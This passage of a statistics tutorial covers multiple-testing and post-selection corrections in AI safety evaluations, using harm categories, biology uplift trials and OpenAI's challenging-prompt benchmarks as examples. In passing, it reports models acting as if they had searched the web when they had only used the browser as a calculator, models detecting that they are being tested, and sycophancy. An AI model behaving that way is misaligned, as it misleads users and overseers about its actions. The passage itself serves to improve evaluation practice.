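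In Kuchibhotla and colleagues' example, which uses Boston house prices and 13 explanatory variables, $K$ is 3.59 instead of 1.96. The intervals are therefore 1.8 times as wide, and a coefficient needs an ordinary p-value below about 0.0003 to count as significant. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among all 53,248 possible coefficients, would need a constant of 4.90. PoSI can use a smaller constant because many of the estimates are highly correlated.

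PoSI's guarantee is for $\beta_{j\cdot M}$, the coefficient in the selected model, which changes with $M$. In the logged conversations, the coefficient of the useless system prompt is zero with the risk flag in the regression and 5.6 points without it, even with unlimited data. If the analyst drops the flag, PoSI gives a valid interval for 5.6. With 40,000 conversations, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the interval would extend at most about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. It would almost certainly exclude zero, which would mislead anyone who read it as an interval for the effect of the system prompt. Dropping the flag can also change the sign. If the prompt really cut harmful answers by 3 points, the target without the flag would be an increase of 2.6.

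Sample splitting, which the online notebook *Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019) recommends as a default, has the same limitation. It works well when the analyst gets the hypothesis from the data, but selecting covariates on one half of the log doesn't remove the confounding from the other half. If the analyst splits the 400 conversations in two and keeps the risk flag only if it is significant in the first half, the test on the second half still rejects a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time.

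PoSI has two good uses in an evaluation. The first is testing claims about the selected covariates themselves, such as which prompt features go with harmful answers, where the coefficient in the chosen regression may be what the evaluator wants to describe. The second is analysing a randomised experiment, where every linear regression that adds prompt features as main effects has the same target, the average effect. PoSI then protects against an analyst who tries several sets of covariates and keeps the lowest p-value. The constant for the intervention's coefficient alone would also be much closer to 1.96, because the different regressions give such similar estimates.

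### Choosing a procedure

The boundary of one covariate for every five observations follows Kolesár and colleagues and is a rule of thumb.

| Assignment | Sample size $n$ and covariates $p$ | Main analysis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts in both arms | Any | Average paired difference | Covers only the models tested |
| Coin flip, separate prompts | $p$ well below $n$ | Difference in means, or regression with covariates fixed in advance and a slope for each arm | Searching over covariate sets |
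| Coin flip, separate prompts | $p$ near or above $n$ | Lasso in each arm, with the unadjusted difference alongside | Intervals slightly too narrow in small samples |
| Operators' choice | $p$ below about $n/5$ | Ordinary regression on all covariates, with standard errors that allow for many covariates | Slightly wider intervals |
| Operators' choice | $p$ between $n/5$ and $n$ | The same, with double selection as a second estimate and the gap between them as a test of sparsity | Low precision as $p$ approaches $n$ |
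| Operators' choice | $p$ near or above $n$ | Double selection or debiased lasso, with known confounders added by hand and several penalties and codings | Depends on sparsity |
| Operators' choice | $n$ in the tens of thousands, relationships probably not linear | Double machine learning with cross-fitting | Depends on accurate predictions of both outcome and assignment |
| Operators' choice | A dozen models or days | A description of the difference, without a test | Too few units to adjust for anything |

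## Choosing a subgroup or outcome after seeing the effects

Searching through harm categories can bias the result because each category has its own estimate, whereas with pairing every set of prompt features gives the same estimate. Each of the 20 differences is an unbiased estimate of the system prompt's effect in that category. But the largest is too large on average, because the evaluator picked it for its size, which is partly due to noise.

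If the system prompt has no effect anywhere and the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches p < 0.05 is

$$1-0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Randomisation doesn't lower this figure, and the exaggeration shows up in real randomised experiments. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) split the users in each of 1,026 randomised tests of changes to a web product into two random halves. The first half gave p < 0.1 in 168 tests, compared with about 103 expected by chance alone. The effects in those 168 tests were generally smaller in the second half, and they shrank more in tests with fewer users.

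The 64% is also based on each test having size 5%, which is wrong for small categories. In the running example, the system prompt changed the verdict on 80 of 400 prompts, or about four per category. An exact paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the changed prompts and computes how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Even if all four changed in the same direction, the p-value would be $2\times(1/2)^4 = 0.125$. A category needs at least six changes to get below 0.05, and if it has exactly six, they must all be in the same direction. With 20 prompts per category, the chance of a false positive in at least one category is therefore about 9%, but the test will also miss most real effects.

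Published safety reports have categories this small. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the extremist propaganda category of the standard refusal test has only 30 prompts. o4-mini handled 28 correctly, scoring 0.93, while o3 scored 1. This is the widest gap between the two models in any harm category of the refusal test, yet an exact paired test of the difference gives p = 0.5.

Suppose the evaluator expands each category to 200 prompts, or 4,000 in all, so that ordinary z-statistics can be used. The largest drop is in self-harm, where the system prompt removes 29 harmful answers and introduces 13. The rate of harmful answers there falls by 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2, so z is 2.5 (counting drops as positive) and the naive p-value is 0.012. Fraud has the second-largest z, at 2.1. If the system prompt had no effect in any category, the largest of the 20 drops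 would still average 1.87 standard errors, or 6 points.

### Correcting for all 20 categories

Simultaneous inference, which PoSI applies to regression coefficients, also works for harm categories. The aim is to keep the chance of one or more false rejections, called the family-wise error rate, at 5% or less.

With $m$ tests, the Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most $0.05/m$. The chance of any false rejection is then at most $m \times 0.05/m = 0.05$, even if the tests are correlated. With 20 categories, the cutoff is 0.0025, or a z of 3.02. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply the smallest p-value by 20 and compare the result with 0.05. For self-harm, the result is 0.25.

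Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the two smallest were 0.001 and 0.0026, Bonferroni would reject only the first and Holm would reject both. Holm doesn't help with self-harm here, because the first comparison fails. The choice did matter in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, where one candidate passed under Holm after six other rejections but failed under Bonferroni.

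A third approach estimates the distribution of the largest statistic by resampling. If the system prompt does nothing, the two answers to a prompt are interchangeable. The evaluator can therefore swap them at random for each prompt, recompute all 20 z's and record the largest absolute value. The corrected p-value is the share of these maxima, over 10,000 rounds, that are at least 2.5. If the categories are independent, it is about 0.22, close to Bonferroni's 0.25.

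*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares such corrections in simulated AI evaluations. With yes-or-no scores, the family-wise error rate was 2.3% for Bonferroni and Holm and 3.5% for the maximum statistic, all below the nominal 5%. The chance of detecting the best option was 21% with Bonferroni and 22% with the other two, so an evaluator would gain much more from extra prompts than from a better correction.

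A category that passes the corrected threshold still has an inflated estimate. To correct for this, Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, work out how the estimate would be distributed among datasets in which the same effects were significant. They report the effect size for which the observed estimate would be the median of that distribution. Suppose self-harm had reached z = 3.3, a drop of 10.6 points. Given that it passed the Bonferroni cutoff of 3.02, the corrected estimate is a drop of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 1 point to a drop of about 16. In their simulations, Bonferroni intervals contained the true effect too rarely when an effect was barely significant, and were wider than necessary when it was highly significant.

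### Correcting for having picked the largest

Conditional inference concerns only the reported category and asks how surprising its result is, given that it came out on top. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, shows that for independent tests the answer is very simple. If a category with no effect beat a runner-up with p-value $p_{(2)}$, its own p-value is spread evenly between 0 and $p_{(2)}$ instead of between 0 and 1. The corrected p-value is therefore

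$$\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}} = \frac{0.0124}{0.0357} = 0.35$$

Knowing that the p-value for fraud was 0.036 removes most of the evidence that the system prompt reduces harmful answers about self-harm, which looked fairly strong from the naive p-value of 0.012 alone.

The result depends heavily on the second-best category. If that category had reached only z = 0.5 (p = 0.62), the corrected p-value for self-harm would be 0.020. The conditional test rejects when $p_{(1)} \le 0.05\,p_{(2)}$ and Bonferroni rejects when $p_{(1)} \le 0.05/20$, so with 20 categories the conditional test is more lenient exactly when the second-best category's p-value, $p_{(2)}$, is above 0.05.

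That makes it a poor choice for an intervention that works broadly. If self-harm and fraud had z's of 5.0 and 4.8, both effects would be beyond serious doubt, and Bonferroni would give self-harm a p-value of about 0.00001, but the conditional p-value would be 0.36. Sood shows that confidence limits have the same weakness, because the conditional lower limit for the winner falls towards minus infinity as the runner-up gets closer to it. A hybrid of the two approaches avoids this, but Sood finds that it can't do much better than splitting the 5% between them and taking the more favourable result.

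### Splitting the sample, and what each correction costs

The third option is to use half of the prompts to choose the category and the other half to test it, where the ordinary test is valid. However, that test has only half the data, and the first half may lead to the wrong choice of category.

Suppose the system prompt affects one category out of 20, and an ordinary test of that category has 80% power (the chance of detecting the effect). The true effect must then be 2.8 standard errors. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.02 to correct for testing 20 categories cuts the power to 41%. If the evaluator instead picks a category using the first half of the data and tests it on the second half, the effect is only 1.98 standard errors in that test, which gives a power of 51% if the evaluator picked the right category. The affected category shows the largest drop of the 20 in the first half only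 55% of the time.

| Method | Chance of detecting the one affected category |
|---|---|
| Category named in advance | 80% |
| Bonferroni over 20 categories | 41% |
| Conditional on being the largest | 37% |
| Half the prompts to choose, half to test | 51% × 55% = 28% |

Naming the category in advance is best when the evaluator has a good reason to expect the effect there. Splitting the data comes last in this comparison, but it is the most flexible method, because the evaluator can use the first half to choose a category in any way, including by reading transcripts and inventing a new one. Bonferroni requires a list of candidates fixed beforehand, and the conditional method requires an explicit selection rule.

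If the effect is similar in every category, an evaluator will detect it far more easily with one test on all 4,000 prompts. That test needs no correction if the evaluator chose it as the main result before seeing the effects.

### When the tests share prompts

The 64%, the conditional p-value of 0.35 and the last two rows of the table all assume that the categories are independent. This is reasonable for harm categories with no prompts in common, unless the evaluator built them from the same templates. If the intervention is a training step, an unlucky seed can shift the results in all 20 categories together.

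Outcomes are rarely independent. An evaluator might, for example, score the same answers for harmfulness, toxicity, severity and refusal. If the intervention has no effect on any of 20 such outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 64% when the outcomes are independent, 42% when every pair of z-statistics has a correlation of 0.5, and about 15% when the correlation is 0.9. Overlapping subgroups, such as long prompts and role-play prompts, also give correlated results, which lowers the chance of a false positive in the same way.

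When outcomes are correlated, Bonferroni remains valid but becomes too strict. The resampling method accounts for the correlation because swapping the two answers to a prompt swaps all the outcomes for that prompt together. Its cutoff for the largest z would be about 2.9 with a correlation of 0.5 and about 2.5 with a correlation of 0.9, compared with 3.0 for independent tests.

Sood's simple ratio doesn't apply to correlated outcomes, but the underlying idea does. Dzemski and colleagues split the other statistics into a part that moves with the winner and a remainder that doesn't, and hold the remainder fixed. Take an evaluator who looks only for drops, with z's of 2.5 and 2.1 and a correlation of 0.5. The remainder for the runner-up is $2.1 - 0.5\times 2.5 = 0.85$. The first outcome would still have won with any z above $0.85/(1-0.5) = 1.7$, so the corrected p-value is

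$$\frac{\Pr(z>2.5)}{\Pr(z>1.7)} = \frac{0.0062}{0.0446} = 0.14$$

With independent outcomes it would again be 0.35. Sample splitting needs no new formula, but the evaluator has to split by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both halves.

### When an algorithm finds the subgroup

Harm categories exist before the evaluation starts, but a search algorithm can also build subgroups from recorded features, such as long prompts that involve role play. The number of candidate subgroups grows quickly. Two recent methods let researchers report a subgroup found this way without setting aside half the data.

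León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, estimate how much the search exaggerated the winner and subtract it. They developed the method for clinical trials where analysts look for patients whom a treatment harms. For prompts it would work like this:

1. List the candidate subgroups using recorded features only, without looking at outcomes. Two numerical features with four cut points each give 16 conditions, and at most 136 subgroups defined by one or two of them.
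2. Estimate the effect in every candidate and select the largest one that passes a minimum threshold.
3. Give each prompt a random weight, shift the estimates of all the candidates accordingly, and select again by the same rule.
4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times. The average amount by which the random weights raised each new winner estimates the exaggeration.
5. Subtract that amount, and use the same draws to compute an interval that allows for the selection.

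All candidates have to share the same weights in each draw, so that the estimates for overlapping subgroups vary together as they would in a fresh sample. The method needs no refitting, and 5,000 draws took less than half a second in the paper's examples. A full bootstrap, which repeated the search 1,000 times, took one to ten minutes.

The guarantee applies to the effect in whichever subgroup the search selected, with the list of candidates taken as fixed. It holds for large samples but is weaker when several candidates have similar effects. Some bias then remains, of about the same order as the standard error, and the interval covers the true effect only if that bias is small relative to the interval's width.

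León and Anderson tested the method on simulated trials modelled on a breast-cancer study, with a subgroup in which the treatment had no effect. The naive analysis overstated the hazard ratio (the relative rate of cancer recurrence) by 57% to 63%, depending on the search algorithm. After correction, the error was between −10% and +7%, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the effect in the selected subgroup 98% to 99% of the time. On the real data from that study, the method did not always agree closely with the full bootstrap. For one subgroup, the two corrections gave hazard ratios of 1.44 and 1.94, though in theory they agree in large samples.

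The correction gives a much better estimate for a flagged subgroup, but it doesn't control how often the search flags a subgroup when none is harmed. In those simulations, the three algorithms declared a harmed subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials.

*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) gives a procedure that controls that error. The analyst starts with the whole population as the candidate subgroup and repeatedly removes parts of it. The analyst sees the results for the removed units and can use them to decide what to remove next, but doesn't see the results for the units still inside. At any stage the analyst can use part of the 5% error allowance to test the current subgroup, and the procedure stops at the first rejection. Because each removal depends only on data outside the remaining subgroup, the data inside still behave like a fresh random sample from it.

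In the example, an evaluator might first remove the prompts that seem least likely to benefit from the system prompt. If the results for the removed prompts show that short prompts gain nothing, the evaluator can remove the remaining short prompts next. The evaluator can use any machine-learning method to choose which prompts to remove. The probability of reporting a subgroup whose average effect is no better than a chosen cutoff stays at 5% or less. In randomised experiments, this holds for large samples under mild conditions.

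Cheng and colleagues report that Chiseling found substantially better subgroups than other methods with comparable guarantees, in simulations and in a reanalysis of a survey experiment. They score a subgroup by multiplying its size by how far its average effect exceeds the cutoff. The guarantee covers only the average effect, so the reported subgroup could still contain a harm category in which the system prompt makes results worse.

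### The Active Site trial

In some safety evaluations, the intervention is access to a model, and researchers test whether it makes people more capable of something dangerous, an increase they call uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by the research nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the steps for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

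| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |

The team registered the primary outcome before the trial began, so the result needs no correction. Four of 77 participants with model access completed all three core tasks, against 5 of 76 without it, and a one-sided test gave P = 0.759. The result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with model access more than doubling the success rate. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

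The trial was planned around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success (a rise to about 17%) and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The primary result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

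The cell-culture result is the best of four secondary outcomes, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues did not correct these outcomes for multiple testing, reasoning that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. That is fair for a reader who was interested in cell culture from the start. But the abstract singles out cell culture as the most notable of the tasks, so a reader who learns of it there is seeing a result selected by comparison with the others. A Bonferroni correction over the four outcomes raises the p-value to 0.24.

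The paper also reports P = 0.025 for cell culture among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Multiplying this by four gives 0.10. Model access could also have affected attendance, which would bias this comparison. The discussion's statement that model access "did improve cell culture performance" is stronger than these results justify. Participants with model access succeeded about six days earlier on this task (P = 0.02), which gives the statement some further support, but the paper presents that analysis as exploratory.

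After seeing how few participants had completed the tasks, the team added a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks, assumes that their effects are related, and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with model access is 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

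The model uses the data efficiently, and pooling pulls extreme results towards the average, which limits the winner's curse. But its estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the tasks have related effects. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, while the model's estimate is 1.32 because it also draws on the results for individual tasks. The pooled result makes a modest benefit plausible and a very large one unlikely. The team turned to the model because completion rates were low, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a test.

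A tally of outcomes can overstate the evidence when the outcomes depend on one another. The group with model access did better on 21 of 22 monitored steps, but a participant has to get through the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so these are far from 22 independent results.

Hong and colleagues also changed one outcome after the laboratory work had finished, lowering the yield required for success in virus production because the supplied materials made the original threshold unrealistic. They did so before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had model access, so the change couldn't favour either group. A test based on reshuffling the group labels would stay valid even if the team had looked at the pooled results before making the change.

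### When a correction can hide a hazard

OpenAI had taken the opposite approach to multiple testing two years earlier, and critics objected. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a randomised study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers on several measures. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

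OpenAI tested every measure for both groups at every stage, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing significant. It added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Critics focused on whether the correction was appropriate, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

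Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction in OpenAI's study was unnecessary and led OpenAI to under-report the risk. He said Bonferroni is meant for exploratory searches with no prior hypothesis. The study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and Marcus thought a single uncorrected test should answer it.

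The correction certainly reduces power a lot. OpenAI used five measures, five stages and two groups, which makes 50 combinations. Correcting for all of them would lower the cutoff to 0.001, and a one-sided test with 80% power at the usual cutoff would then have only 27% power. Marcus is also right that a single main test fixed in advance needs no correction. But OpenAI's report presents accuracy as one of five measures and doesn't name a primary test, so choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would also be a selection.

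Marcus's other evidence has the same weakness. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages, which Marcus compares to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people answered all five sets of questions, so the results aren't independent. Marcus also highlights the formulation stage, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against 1 of 25 without it. An exact one-sided test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.17, even before correcting for the choice of stage. Marcus proposes a larger study of experts with one preregistered test, which would answer the question much better than reanalysing these results.

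OpenAI acknowledged that most statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while in evaluations of model risk a false negative could be far worse. To guard against false negatives, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers decide on the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruit enough participants to detect it with 95% power at the usual 5% significance level. This takes about two thirds more participants than 80% power.

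The same paper recommends that anyone who wants to claim safety should run an equivalence test, which tests whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. This standard is hard to meet for a single category. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the system prompt changes the harmful rate in a category by less than 3 points either way. With 200 prompts and a standard error of 3.2 points, the test's 90% interval extends 5.3 points either side of the estimate, so the category would fail even if the observed difference were zero. It would need over 600 prompts to have any chance of passing.

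How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. An evaluator who picks self-harm from 20 categories and reports that a safeguard works for those prompts should correct, because a false positive would mean trusting a safeguard that does nothing there. For an evaluator looking for categories that the safeguard makes worse, missing a real effect is the more serious error. In the earlier comparison, Bonferroni would miss the affected category 59% of the time. Testing without correction would miss it only 20% of the time, but would raise at least one false alarm in most evaluations.

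AI evaluations have a good solution to this dilemma because new prompts are easy to obtain. The evaluator can flag every category with p < 0.05, then retest each flagged category at the same threshold, using only new prompts. A category with no effect passes both tests with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. This equals the Bonferroni cutoff for 20 categories, so the overall false-positive rate is again at most 5%. If the second sample is as large as the first, the power is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, compared with 41% for Bonferroni. If it is twice as large, the power is 78%. Only about one in 20 categories with no effect is flagged, so retesting takes few extra prompts.

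*SafeStart* (2026) does something similar with models instead of prompts. It tests how safety changes when operators run certain models with fewer internal components active to save computation. *SafeStart* chose its main set of tests after two models had already run, which could have biased the choice, so it also reports the results for the five models that ran afterwards, a total of 15 tests. After Holm's correction, harmful answers significantly increased in two of those tests and decreased on two other models.

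*Mind the GAP* (2026) shows how to separate planned and unplanned tests in one report. It studies how system prompts, including one that reinforces safety, affect the behaviour of six AI agents. The paper applies a Bonferroni correction to its 18 planned comparisons between prompts, and 16 remained significant. It reports differences between subject domains without correction and labels them exploratory. However, the planned tests treated repeated runs of the same scenario as independent, which makes the standard errors too small. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 results remained significant, including all six comparisons of a neutral prompt with the safety prompt.

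Research teams can rarely afford to repeat a study with human participants. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the trial cost $1.9 million. He describes it as informative, partly because its results surprised most of the experts who had forecast them, but warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in real use and shouldn't be the only basis for judging risk. At that price, a team has to decide in advance which outcome the trial should have the most statistical power to detect an effect on. For a task that only 6% of participants complete, a measure of partial progress may be a better choice than final success.

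## Choosing test prompts and system prompts by their scores

Retesting on new prompts works only if nobody picked those prompts because of how models answered them. Evaluators often build a test from requests that an earlier model handled badly, because a test that models nearly always pass can't show whether an intervention helps. But choosing prompts by their scores can make a useless intervention look effective, and so can trying many system prompts and reporting the best.

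### Prompts on which the baseline failed

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts. A baseline model gives an unsafe answer 30% of the time on half of them and 2% of the time on the other half, so its average failure rate is 16%. An evaluator runs every prompt once and keeps the ones that get an unsafe answer, about 150 from the first half and 10 from the second.

If the evaluator reruns the same model on those 160 prompts with no intervention, it should fail on about 150 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.02 = 45 of them, or 28%. The failure rate has dropped from 100% to 28% although nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because the prompts were selected partly for their risk and partly by chance, and only the risk carries over to the rerun. An evaluator who collects failures, adds a useless system prompt and reruns the same prompts would credit it with removing 72% of the failures.

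The evaluator can remove this error by running the 160 prompts again in both arms and ignoring the run used to select them. A useless system prompt then leaves both arms at 28%, while one that halves the risk on every prompt gives 14% against a baseline of 28%.

A second error remains when the two arms use different models. If another model also fails on 16% of the pool, but its weak points are unrelated to the baseline's, it still fails on 16% of the selected prompts, while the baseline fails on 28%. The baseline looks 12 points worse even though the two models are equally safe on the full pool. With 160 prompts, that gap is 2.7 standard errors (p = 0.008), and a larger pool would make it more significant.

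One pair of formulas covers both errors. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that models A and B fail on a given prompt, with bars for averages over the pool. Among prompts on which A failed once, the expected failure rates in a fresh run are

$$\text{A: }\ \bar p_A + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_A)}{\bar p_A} \qquad\qquad \text{B: }\ \bar p_B + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{\bar p_A}$$

In the example, the variance is 0.14², or 0.0196, and dividing it by 0.16 gives the 12 percentage points added to A's rate. B's rate rises by the same amount only if B is weak on exactly the same prompts as A. If three quarters of A's weak prompts were also weak for B, B would score 22%.

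Turning off random sampling, so that a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, makes the second error worse. Each $p_A$ is then 0 or 1, so the baseline fails again on all the selected prompts, while the unrelated model still fails on 16%. Even a system prompt's effect can be overstated here, because an irrelevant extra sentence may change which prompts the model fails on. A good control is a placebo, such as a harmless sentence of the same length. If the placebo also appears to reduce failures, the selection is probably responsible.

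Further training produces a new model, so the same problem can arise. Suppose a training step lowers the failure rate from 30% to 20% on the weak prompts and raises it from 2% to 12% on the others. The average across all prompts stays at 16%, but the rate on the selected prompts falls from 28% to about 20%.

The table gives the expected failure rates when the two arms are equally safe on the pool. The rows with two models assume that the models' weak points are unrelated.

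| Design | Expected rates | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original failures against new answers with the intervention | 100% and 28% | Nothing |
| Fresh answers from one model, with and without a system prompt | 28% and 28% | The system prompt's effect where this model tends to fail |
| Fresh answers from two models, prompts chosen by one model's failures | 28% and 16% | Whether the second model shares the first one's weak points |
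| Fresh answers from two models, prompts on which either failed | 22% and 22% | Which model is safer on prompts that are hard for at least one of them |
| Fresh answers on a random sample of the pool | 16% and 16% | Which model is safer on the pool |

An evaluator can also use the hard prompts and still estimate the average for the whole pool. For example, they can keep all 160 prompts that produced failures, add a random 160 of the other 840, and give each added prompt a weight of 5.25 (840/160). In a fresh run, the baseline fails on 28% of the original 160 and 14% of the added prompts, for a weighted average of 16%.

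### How OpenAI describes its challenging prompts

OpenAI reports in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that recent models had scored almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for disallowed content. It therefore added a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, with long conversations "representative of production data". In the card's section on disallowed content, OpenAI doesn't explain how it made a representative set harder. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it describes the same benchmarks as "representative of challenging examples from production data". This description makes it clearer that someone selected the examples, but it doesn't include the selection rule.

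Williams, Sheahan and colleagues state the rule in a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They write that these evaluations consist of production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, but they don't identify the model or models.

The first error shouldn't affect the comparisons in these cards, because OpenAI takes its figures for earlier models from recent versions of those models, not from the failures used to select the prompts. The second error could affect them if most of the prompts came from the failures of one older model, because a newer model with different weak points would then look safer than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). To interpret that result, a reader would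 need to know which models originally failed on those requests. It also matters when an evaluation was built, and a September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarified which of its alignment evaluations were constructed after training.

One kind of request can also have a large effect on the score of a selected set. On the challenging prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. These requests don't violate its policies.

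Testing on selected prompts can still lead to the right conclusion about an intervention. OpenAI measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early randomised tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

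### Forecasting from ordinary conversations

Williams and colleagues take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, rather than selecting for failures. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model marks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, they grade real traffic the same way and compare the results with the forecast. The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covers four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It leaves out business accounts, coding traffic, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data.

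The challenging prompts provide baseline forecasts for nine categories of disallowed content. If a new model gives more unsafe answers in a category than its predecessor did, the forecast is that this content will become more common in real use. Nine categories and three model changes give 27 forecasts.

| Actual change in production rate | Deployment simulation: correct direction | Challenging prompts: correct direction |
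|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| By less than a factor of 1.5 | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The gap between 92% and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. On extremism, none of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts, so the baseline forecast no change three times, and Williams and colleagues count each tie as a wrong answer. This is a real weakness of the baseline, because extremist content in production rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though only to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. But it arises mostly because the models no longer failed on any of the test prompts. The other two disagreements between the forecasts are both on violent wrongdoing, where production rates fell while unsafe answers to the challenging prompts rose. Even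 if the forecasts are treated as independent, an exact paired test gives p = 0.06 for the 13 larger changes and 0.29 for all 27.

The results also don't isolate selection as the cause. Williams and colleagues give several other reasons why ordinary evaluations may predict real use badly, including narrow coverage and models detecting that they are being tested. The challenging prompts show 14 deteriorations, 10 improvements and 3 ties, whereas they should show mostly improvements if selection simply made newer models look better. Their results go up in every category except extremism for GPT-5.1, and down in every category except extremism for GPT-5.2. One reading is that these prompts track a model's general caution and miss changes in particular categories.

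The challenging prompts don't show how common a problem is in production. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, but the rate in production was 63 per 100,000 replies, over 300 times lower. Deployment simulation forecasts production rates, and most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this and most other large errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they removed those differences, the largest error from using the previous model's conversations was about 2.5-fold.

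The preregistered tests for GPT-5.4 were less favourable than the headline figure. Deployment simulation did not beat the forecast that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. The comparison with the challenging prompts first gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake that had made the challenging-prompt forecasts too weak, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They don't present that result as confirmatory.

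An evaluator can use the same design to test an intervention by running both arms on one random sample of conversations, but the sample must be large. Detecting a fall from 16 to 8 unsafe replies per 100,000 with 80% power takes roughly 300,000 conversations per arm, while 160 prompts selected for failures are enough to detect a fall from 28% to 14%. Even a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it with the weighting method from the 1,000-prompt example.

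Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat, they were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent traffic. The WildChat conversations weren't selected for their failures, so a sample can be a poor guide simply because it comes from an older population.

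### The best of 20 system prompts

Developers often try many wordings of a system prompt and report the score of the best. That score is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true score of 50%, and the evaluator scores each on its own 400 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. As with the 20 harm categories, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 4.7 points, too high.

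Candidates usually share the same items, so that an easy set of items lifts all of them together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, the expected excess for $K$ equally good candidates is

$$e_K \times SE \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

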